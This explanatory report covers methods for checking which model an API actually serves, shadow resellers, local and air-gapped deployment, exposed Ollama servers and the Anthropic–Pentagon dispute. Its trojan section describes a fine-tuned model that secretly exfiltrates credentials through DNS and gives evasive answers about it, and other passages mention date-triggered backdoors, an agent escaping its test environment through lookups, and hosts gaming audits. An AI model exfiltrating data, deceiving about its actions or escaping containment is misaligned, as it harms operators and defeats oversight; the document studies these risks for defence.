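The test needs log-probabilities, which few hosts provide. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them. The other recent tests use data that nearly every host returns.

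*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies language models by their predictable answers to requests for random choices. When asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always said 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly said 53. Bruckner collected answers to ten such questions in four languages from 165 models, at an average cost of $0.21 per model. An auditor can verify an endpoint by comparing its answers with those from a trusted copy. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed substituted models were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 question-language combinations, which takes about 120 queries, both were 10.6%.

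An error rate of 7.3% is high if most hosts are honest. If an auditor checked 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 served the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of those 50 but also flag about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so most accusations would be false. The error rate may also be higher in practice, because Bruckner's impostors could be any of the other 164 models, while a dishonest host is more likely to choose a smaller model from the same family as the real one.

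*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models that act as agents, including those behind services that return only the model's action and no text. The auditor offers the model several interchangeable tools, such as three that can each create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and never flagged a model as different from itself.

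Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model and uses them to calculate how probable each token of a returned answer was. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. The auditor gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

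Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of surprisal under the model at that point, and the sums run over the whole answer. An answer from the real model should score near 0 and seldom above 3. If an honest host uses an unusual temperature, all the scores shift together, so Mei and colleagues first find the temperature that centres the batch on zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. In one of their four test settings, they flagged an endpoint if more than seven of 200 answers did so.

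The test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 real endpoints presumed honest. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the answers were long, it detected the previous release of the same Qwen model, as served by its developer, at most 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers.

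| Test | What the auditor needs | Queries and cost | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (October 2024) | Returned text and a trusted reference | 250 answers from each source, under $1 | Typically misses about 23% of quantised or watermarked versions, with 5% false alarms |
| Log-probability tracking (December 2025) | Log-probabilities from the endpoint | Ten one-token requests from each source; hourly requests cost about $0.14 a year | AUC of 0.915 on small changes |
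| Single-token fingerprints (July 2026) | Returned text and a trusted reference | About 120 one-word answers for the short version | 10.6% false alarms and 10.6% misses; 7.3% each for the full version |
| Tool-use probes (September 2026) | An endpoint that lets the model call tools, and a trusted reference | 1,000 queries, under $1 | None on 630 pairs of different models; one false alarm in 15 trials with altered system prompts |
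| Likelihood tails (October 2026) | Returned text and the claimed model's weights | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a GPU | At most 6.9% false alarms; detects 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

The error rates are not directly comparable, because a swap to an unrelated model is much easier to detect than a slight edit or an occasional substitution. The choice of test depends more on the auditor's access to the model than on these rates. An auditor can use likelihood tails only for open-weight models. Text-based tests of a closed model need a reference the auditor trusts, usually the developer's own API.

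Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, which they could not confirm. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They say they contacted four providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

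### Shadow APIs

Developers such as OpenAI do not sell access in every country, and some customers find the official prices too high. Resellers fill the gap with services that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). These services offer a well-known model through an undisclosed route, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. In March 2026 the researchers identified 17 of them and found 187 research papers that had used them. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services had shut down by the time the study was finished.

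Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three of the services, with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) looked like a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model only loosely.

In six of the eleven cases, the apparent substitute was a weaker model. Two services that sold GPT-5 seemed to serve GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and two that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to serve its ordinary chat model. In four cases, the apparent substitute was larger or newer than the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A host trying to save money would be unlikely to do that, so the tool may have been wrong, or a reseller may have served whatever it had available. In the last case, the apparent substitute was an older version of the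 advertised DeepSeek model. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on six endpoints that they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, about one of the eleven failures would be due to chance.

Some of the worst results came from endpoints that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API but about 37% through each of three resellers, although LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash each time. The three resellers' answers also matched those from Google's API at nearly the same rate, just under 50%. The resellers may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting, but the study could not establish the cause.

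Safety results also differed. In one jailbreak test, where researchers try to trick a model into helping with harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher using a shadow API would have concluded that the official model was safer than it was.

### Many configurations under one dated name

Most identity tests check whether an endpoint serves model A or model B. Ristea and Mavroudis focus more on changes within a single named model, which its provider would not regard as a substitution. OpenAI's older API returns a code called system_fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names.

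Each model name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers. Dated names varied almost as much as undated ones. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which a customer might choose because it should not change, returned 129 different codes in two months.

This shows that the field is useless as an identifier, but not that the model's behaviour changed 129 times. OpenAI has not published what the code covers, and a new one might mean only a different group of servers. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same snapshot from June to December 2025 with their much more sensitive test and detected no change in it or in any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that most of this variation has little effect on the answers. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left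 it out of its newer API.

### Honest hosts that fail the tests

Two identical requests to the same model can get slightly different log-probabilities, because rounding varies with the graphics processor and with the other requests the server processes at the same time. A test for model changes has to allow for this noise, which causes more false alarms the more often an auditor tests. Hourly tests at 5% significance would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed some real changes.

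A hidden system prompt is a bigger problem because it can make a test flag a model whose weights haven't changed. Wang and colleagues changed only the system message of five small models. When the message was a single space, Model Equality Testing flagged three of the five. Across three different messages, it raised 10 false alarms in 15 trials, while the tool-use test raised one. Hosts often add such text. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% reported token counts that did not match the model's official chat template. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged could therefore have been serving the right weights with a few extra words before the prompt.

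Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the customer wants to know. The xAI incidents involved a changed system prompt and mattered a good deal to users. A test that ignores system prompts is good for detecting whether a host has swapped the model, but it might have missed the instruction to disregard criticism of Musk, which had no obvious connection to the choice of a calendar tool.

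### Hosts that recognise a test

A dishonest host can send suspected test queries to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a harder case, in which the provider tunes a new configuration until it gives the old answers to the questions auditors are known to use, so that no number of those questions would reveal the change. They suggest keeping a second set of questions private and replacing it regularly. If the public questions show no change and the private ones do, the provider has probably adapted to the test.

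An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 probes. It passed the test on those 48 but failed on 12 it had not seen. Telling a substitute which model to imitate did not work at all. Sending only some of the requests to the substitute worked better, and the test no longer detected it once the real model handled 40% or 50% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A host could then save considerable money on the rest and still pass the audit.

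Auditors can also try to make their queries look ordinary. To do this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* avoids recognisable query patterns when it compares an endpoint with a local copy of the real model. Bruckner argues that requests for a random number also blend in with normal traffic, because an auditor can reword them endlessly. But in *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a simple text classifier on several families of probe, including random-number questions, and it recognised 98% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users' requests. It is therefore uncertain whether random-number questions would go unnoticed, and Bruckner has not yet tested whether rewording them preserves the fingerprint.

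Behavioural tests mainly make cheating harder for a determined host. Proof would have to come from hardware attestation on the machine that runs the model, which would require the host's cooperation.

### Swaps in the middle of a conversation

Tian's main finding, published in November 2026, is that a reseller saved 52% to 61% of its bill on eight-turn conversations by forwarding the first four turns to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. This kind of API doesn't store conversations, so the customer's program resends the whole conversation with each message, and later turns cost much more than early ones. Turns five to eight accounted for 79% of the input tokens.

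The swap is also hard to notice because a model that continues a conversation picks up the style of the earlier replies. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 97% of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations, but 72% of the time when it had replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, detection fell from 87% to 54%. Retraining the classifier on swapped conversations helped only with substitutes included in the retraining. When Tian had another model paraphrase the earlier replies, much of the effect disappeared, which suggests that the substitute was copying style more than content.

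Direct questions, such as a request to flip a coin, still detected every substitute after a swap. But they also produced false positives, because a long conversation changes how the real model answers. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, usually chose 3 as its random digit in a new conversation and 7 in a long one. When Tian set the threshold using new conversations, the test flagged the unswapped Gemma in every long session and the unswapped Sonnet in 28%. Model Equality Testing, with new conversations as its reference, rejected all nine models Tian tried, in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

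Tian's solution is to compare replies generated from the same conversation history. At each audited turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the developer's official API four times, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how closely it resembles the claimed model's writing. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. A last place happens by chance one time in five, so a single turn proves little, but low ranks on four turns are strong evidence.

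In a test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the real models, this procedure wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of swapped ones. It took 16 extra calls, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The auditor has to make these calls at about the time the reseller replies. When Tian collected the references two to four days later, the procedure wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions.

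The main experiments covered chat. Tian considers coding agents the most common use of such resellers, but these agents have long system prompts and run tools, and a small pilot with that kind of prompt never executed the tools. The test also requires access to the official API, which many customers of shadow APIs lack because the developer does not sell to their country.

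## Local and offline deployment

A company that runs a model on its own hardware can hash the files to check which model it is using, instead of guessing from the answers. But it also takes on work that a host would otherwise do, including patching the software and controlling who can access it.

| | Hosted API | On-device model updated by its vendor | Connected local deployment | Air-gapped local deployment |
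|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The host, at any time | The vendor, through updates | The customer's administrators, and outsiders whose updates the server fetches | The customer's administrators, and whoever carries in files |
| How the operator would notice | By testing the answers | From a version number or the vendor's notice | By checking hashes | By checking hashes |
| Who patches the software | The host | The vendor | The customer | The customer, after someone carries in the fix |
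| Who sees the data | The host and the customer | The user, and the vendor if a feature sends data back | The customer, unless some component contacts an outside service | The customer |
| Who can copy the weights | The host's staff | The vendor's staff, and sometimes a skilled device owner | Administrators, and anyone who breaks into the server | Administrators, and anyone who can reach the machine or its backups |
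| Who can withdraw the model | The host, or a government that gives it an order | The vendor | Usually only the customer | Usually only the customer |

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method had turned up only minor software flaws that were already known.

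The models came back in stages. In late June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Customers had been without it for nearly three weeks, and the restored service differed slightly because Anthropic had added new guardrails.

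A model on the customer's own disk would have kept running. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. To withdraw such a model, a government would have to find each operator and order it to stop. The US export list also has no entry for model weights, because in May 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have created one, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

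Customers of hosted models have little basis for predicting the next withdrawal. The Trump administration has since set up a framework for advanced models but had not published it by mid-October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders do not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

Local deployment could not have preserved access to Fable 5 because Anthropic does not release its weights. Customers would have needed a different model, already tested and stored locally, to switch to when they lost access. Hugging Face gave similar advice after its July break-in, when commercial models refused to process its attack logs.

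### Data that stays in the building

Prompts sent to a hosted model pass through the host's computers, and the host may keep them. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study attempts to get around the safeguards. A local model doesn't require sharing this data with a vendor, but an operator should check that the model really runs locally.

Ollama, the program in the river-standards build, can list models whose names end in ":cloud" alongside those stored on disk. These cloud models run on Ollama's servers, so prompts sent to them leave the premises. A setting turns the cloud functions off. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 scanned Ollama servers that were open to the internet and found at least one cloud model listed on 79% of them. A listing does not prove that anyone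 used the model or that the server was signed in to an Ollama account.

### A trojan in the weights

Running a model locally does not remove behaviour planted in it before delivery. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), both of JFrog, tested how much harm such behaviour can do on a machine with almost no network access. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with a rank-32 adapter so that it acts at the start of a conversation in which it has a shell tool, meaning that it can run commands through the surrounding software. The model issues a single command that reads a secret, such as an access key, from the machine's settings and sends it to the attacker. It then answers the user's question normally.

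The secret leaves through DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. A computer sends its lookup to a resolver, a program that queries other servers until it reaches the one responsible for that name. An attacker who runs that last server sees the lookup, so it can carry data out even though the victim's computer never contacts the attacker directly. Firewalls often let lookups through because so much software needs them.

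The training set contained 1,944 conversations, and the researchers ran every command in a disposable container before adding it to the set. Some conversations taught the model to do nothing when it had no shell tool or when the conversation was already under way. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer.

Haryati and Zychlinski then tried the model with five formats that agent software uses for commands, each under nine conditions. It behaved as they had trained it to in all 45 combinations. It sent the secret in the 25 combinations where there was one to take and a working way to send it out. In the other 20, it failed without a visible error or made no attempt. System prompts that forbade startup commands did not stop it in any of 20 trials. When the researchers asked it directly whether it had run anything, its answers were evasive in all ten trials. The original Qwen3-8B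 never attempted the theft in 24 runs. The altered model solved all 12 ordinary chat and coding tasks, and the original solved 11.

A company that tested this model in a chat window would see nothing wrong, because the model has no shell tool there. If the company gave it a shell in a test environment and read the log, it would find the command at the start of the first conversation, worded the same way every time. A more patient attacker would make the behaviour rarer. The experiment used one small model and one fake secret, and the theft failed on machines that lacked a common lookup program.

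### Restricting the network and the tools

Haryati and Zychlinski also varied what the model could reach.

| What the model could use | Did it try to steal the secret? | Did the secret get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell tool and ordinary internet access | Yes | Yes, in all five trained formats |
| Shell tool, with a firewall that blocked everything except name lookups | Yes | Yes, in five of six formats |
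| Shell tool, with the same firewall and lookups only for approved names | Yes | No, and the refused lookups appeared in the resolver's log |
| Shell tool and no network | Yes | No |
| No shell tool | No | No |

The researchers had left the sixth format in the second row out of the training. The approved list in the third row is the most useful measure for a company that cannot disconnect its server, since it costs little and the refused lookups also show that something is wrong, if somebody reads the log. OpenAI adopted this kind of list after one of its research agents, which nobody had trained to misbehave, found that it could use name lookups to get out of its test environment.

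Blocking outbound traffic stops theft, but the model in the fourth row still ran a command on the machine, and no network rule would have stopped that command from deleting the company's files. Removing the shell tool prevents this, but a model without tools can still give a false figure for a particular dam, and staff may carry that figure out of the building in a report. The engineering company's assistant only answers questions about standards, so it needs neither a shell nor the internet. A coding agent needs at least one of them for most of its work, and Haryati and Zychlinski think that most agents would be of little use fully offline.

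For agents that must keep their tools, the researchers recommend storing no credentials where the agent can read them, planting fake ones that raise an alarm when anyone uses them, and checking commands before they run, especially at the start of a conversation. They cite a 2026 experiment with a backdoor called SilentCall, in which a program that inspected each tool call caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones. SilentCall activates when the computer's clock reaches a chosen year, so it needs no outside signal and would work on a disconnected machine if the harmful action did not depend on the network.

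### Servers that strangers can reach

Ollama accepts requests without a password. It normally answers only programs on the same computer, but the standard instructions for running it in Docker, a container system, open its port to other machines. Many tutorials also tell users to open the port so that colleagues can connect. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue in *InferD* that open servers are a predictable result of this design, because the makers of serving software assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. Scanners list a newly opened server within hours.

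Rapid7's November scan, the latest internet-wide count of open Ollama servers, found 7,675. Rapid7 read each server's list of models and sent no prompts. On 4,209 servers (54.8%), the list showed signs of access by strangers, such as models fetched from a bare network address or a throwaway registry. On 3,091 servers, it contained marker names that intruders seem to leave to record which servers accept commands. Markers from June were still there in November, so the owners had apparently not checked their lists for five months.

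Strangers who can reach such a server can also delete its models and create new ones. Somebody could therefore replace the engineering company's assistant with a different model under the same name, and staff would go on using it. In Rapid7's data, 1,190 servers listed names such as gpt-4o or claude-3-opus, probably small models that someone had renamed. Another 55 had entries that pointed to system files, including password files. Cornelißen cautions that these entries show which files the intruders wanted, but not whether they obtained them.

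Counts of open servers vary widely with the method. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) contacted every IPv4 address on Ollama's default port once a day for a year and counted those that returned a valid reply. They found 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026, and 152,137 over the whole year. But 26.4% of the addresses in the yearly total appeared on only one day, so that total reflects turnover more than the number of servers open at any one time. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a similar cumulative total of 175,108 hosts.

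A scan of one port also misses some servers. The scanning company Censys checks all ports, and its *Ollama Drama* (2025) found that over 25% of open Ollama servers did not use the default port. If that was still true in February 2026, the real number that day was above 21,000. Rapid7's lower figure does not prove that exposure has since fallen, because its scan and that of Xu and colleagues may have covered different parts of the internet. Germany had the most servers in Rapid7's scan but accounted for 9% of Xu and colleagues' observations, compared with 29% for China.

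Ollama is one of many such programs. Censys counted 267,915 addresses with AI-related software open to the internet in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The largest of the 44 products counted, n8n, connects AI agents to other services and stores the passwords for them. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% were running one with at least one critical flaw.

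Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, has tracked since April 2026. Most of the victims seemed to be running vulnerable versions of open-source AI services. The malware mined cryptocurrency on the infected servers and used them to find more victims. It probably got into LiteLLM servers through a flaw that the project had fixed in April, a month before the attackers began scanning widely.

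### Owners who do not patch

Xu and colleagues also measured how quickly owners of open Ollama servers install fixes. For each of five flaws, they listed the addresses running a version older than the fix, then checked them again on 13 February 2026, about two months to a year later. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared from the scan, and most of the others were still running an old version. For a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.12.4, the share of servers running an older version fell from 61% to 41% in two months, but mainly because new servers ran newer software.

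Other products are upgraded more often. Help Net Security reports that 5% to 9% of open servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, upgraded each month. If every server had the same chance of upgrading in any month, between 46% and 68% would have upgraded within a year. For Cleo MFT, a file-transfer product, 1.9% of servers upgraded each month until criminals began exploiting two critical flaws, after which 63% of the servers still online moved to a newer version.

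The Ollama figures probably understate how many owners patch. Someone who upgraded and also closed the port, or whose address changed, would count as having disappeared. Some of the servers on old versions may also be decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy, InferD, imitates an Ollama server with a flaw from 2024. A server open to the whole internet without a password is also more likely than most to have a careless owner, so a company with an IT department should do better. The company would still need someone whose job includes reading Ollama's release notes, which a customer of a hosted API does not need.

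### Updating an air-gapped system

Disconnecting the server from the internet prevents strangers from reaching it and stops automatic updates. Vendors now supply some of their most advanced models for disconnected networks. In August 2025 Google began offering Gemini on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in a customer's own data centre. Anthropic describes itself as the first company to put frontier models on classified US government networks, in June 2024 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, but not from Anthropic, whose lawsuits over its exclusion have had mixed results. Customers with closed networks do not always hold the weight files, since a contractor may run the machines.

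If the engineering company disconnected its own server, it could bring in a new model as follows:

1. **Collect.** On a connected machine that does nothing else, an employee downloads one exact version of every component, verifies the publisher's signatures where they exist, scans the files and records their hashes. The components include the inference server and the chat template as well as the weights.
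2. **Carry.** The employee copies the files to new media, such as a write-once disc or an unused drive. The list of hashes travels separately, for example on paper with a colleague, because someone who can alter the drive could also alter a list stored on it.
3. **Check.** Inside, a second person connects the media to an import machine that has no link to the live system, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.
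4. **Test.** The company installs the files on a staging copy, a separate machine with the same hardware, software and settings as the live server but none of its data. Staff ask the old and new versions the same questions. They also give the model whatever tools it will have in use, with fake credentials in place, and record every command and network request.
5. **Approve.** Two people sign off the results and the list of hashes. An administrator then installs exactly those files on the live server and checks the hashes again after the model has loaded.
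6. **Keep a way back.** The company stores the complete previous bundle, including the old server software and settings, and practises restoring it.

Hashes show only that the files inside match the files the employee downloaded. Haryati and Zychlinski's trojan would pass steps 1 to 3. Step 4 would catch it, but only because the staging copy provides the same tools as the live server. Step 4 would miss a backdoor if nobody typed its trigger during testing. Running some tests with the clock set several years ahead would cover date triggers like SilentCall's.

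The drive itself can also carry malware in. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, and probably arrived on removable media. A malicious program inside could also write stolen data to a drive that somebody later takes out and plugs into a connected computer. A company can avoid this by never taking import media out again. Other breaches of the air gap are more ordinary, such as a technician connecting a laptop with a mobile modem for an afternoon of remote support.

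If someone carries update files to an offline server once a month, a security fix waits 15 days on average, and testing might add another five. On a connected server, that delay could give attackers enough time to exploit the flaw. It matters less on an isolated server, where only someone already inside can use the flaw. An offline server also cannot detect whether it is missing a newer version. The Update Framework's timestamp file would not help, because it would expire between deliveries and the server would then reject all updates. A company's own expiry dates for its pins still work if they allow slightly more time than the interval between deliveries.

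Rolling back a faulty model does not undo its edits to documents or the decisions staff have made from its answers. Restoring old server software also brings back any flaws that the newer version had fixed.

None of these steps protects the company from dishonest administrators. An administrator who can replace the weights can usually also replace the program that checks them. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the approved hashes and the logs on a machine that the model server's administrators cannot change, and having a different person run the check from there. Someone with access to the server room can remove a disk or start the machine from a different one. Encrypting the disk protects the weights and the company's documents if someone steals it, but does little while the server is running.

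### Weights on customers' hardware

A vendor that installs its model on a customer's hardware takes risks that it would avoid by hosting the model itself. An administrator can copy the files, and a model that runs on one server fits on a portable drive. If the vendor has 100 customer sites and each has a 0.5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year is about 39%. A single loss may make the weights public, because a thief can publish the files. The engineering company has less at stake, since anyone can already download its base model. However, its adapter is small, easy to copy and trained on the company's own documents.

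Customers can also remove a model's safeguards. An administrator can switch off any filters and system prompt the vendor supplies, since these are separate from the model. The model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests is only slightly harder to remove. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2023 experiment by Lermen and colleagues in which training a LoRA adapter cheaply undid a model's safety training.

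The vendor would be unlikely to find out. Anthropic says it expects people to find ways around Fable 5's safeguards and therefore relies partly on monitoring to detect and stop them. A vendor cannot monitor an air-gapped model, and SentinelLABS notes that self-hosted models in general lack the central access controls and abuse prevention of a hosted platform.

The vendor also cannot recall a local copy. Anthropic switched off two models for every customer on the day it received the order, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a downloaded model could only publish a warning and hope that operators read it. This protects customers from withdrawals they do not want, but leaves them exposed when a withdrawal would be justified.

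Vendors can keep some control by supplying the model inside a sealed machine, encrypting the weights so that only approved, protected hardware can decrypt them, reserving a right to inspect the site, or issuing a licence file that expires. An expiring licence works without a network connection because the software only has to check the date. The model can therefore stop working even on an air-gapped system if the vendor declines to renew the file or its government forbids renewal, so a customer that chose such a system to avoid sudden withdrawal should ask about licence expiry before signing.

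## Vendor control after handover: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented test of whether a vendor can change a model after delivering it. In March 2026 the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could switch off or alter its Claude models in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic sued, which put both sides' technical claims on the public record. Within months the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this.

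### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a version for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon did not at first see these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

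That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

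Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

### The claim about interference during an operation

The Pentagon made its technical case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology, or alter the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would operate a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

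Michael gave two main examples of conduct that had made him distrust Anthropic. By his account, the company's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line, which he described as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation while talking to another Pentagon supplier. Press reports that Anthropic filed with the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use of Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

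### What Anthropic can do to an installed copy

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who said that its part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the installed copy, or see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

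An installed model also does not degrade or change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Before a new model goes into use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

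All of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. The government was well placed to do so, because the model ran on systems that the Pentagon and its contractors controlled. This makes the evidence stronger than a vendor's uncontested account of its own product would be in most disputes. Michael said that the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. The government even relied on Anthropic's description of the tests in its own arguments.

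By the time of the ruling, the government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had conceded the risk was "entirely unfounded". It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

The evidence covers only what Anthropic can do to models installed on national security systems, not what the companies that run the servers could change. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer on the services it controls.

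### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August under the older of the two laws, a 2010 law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks, so in Lin's view it did not fit the definition. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first.

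The government also argued that, because AI models are opaque, a future version of Claude might contain a change that the Pentagon had not approved and could not easily detect. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on its intended tasks and decides when to install a new one, and that it had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

The ruling was reasonable on the evidence, but it does not establish that the tests would work. Research supports the government's worry more strongly than its lawyers did. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily have missed the backdoors in Anthropic's own *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Nobody in the case presented evidence that Claude contained such a backdoor.

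### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out this law's definition, under which the threat can come from "any person", while the older law requires an adversary. After sabotage and malicious functions, the definition's list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate", where the older law has "otherwise subvert".

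Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its plain meaning and reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, since the older law does require something like hostility.

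The D.C. Circuit majority relied heavily on restrictions that Anthropic deliberately builds into Claude. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written constitution whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. The court noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

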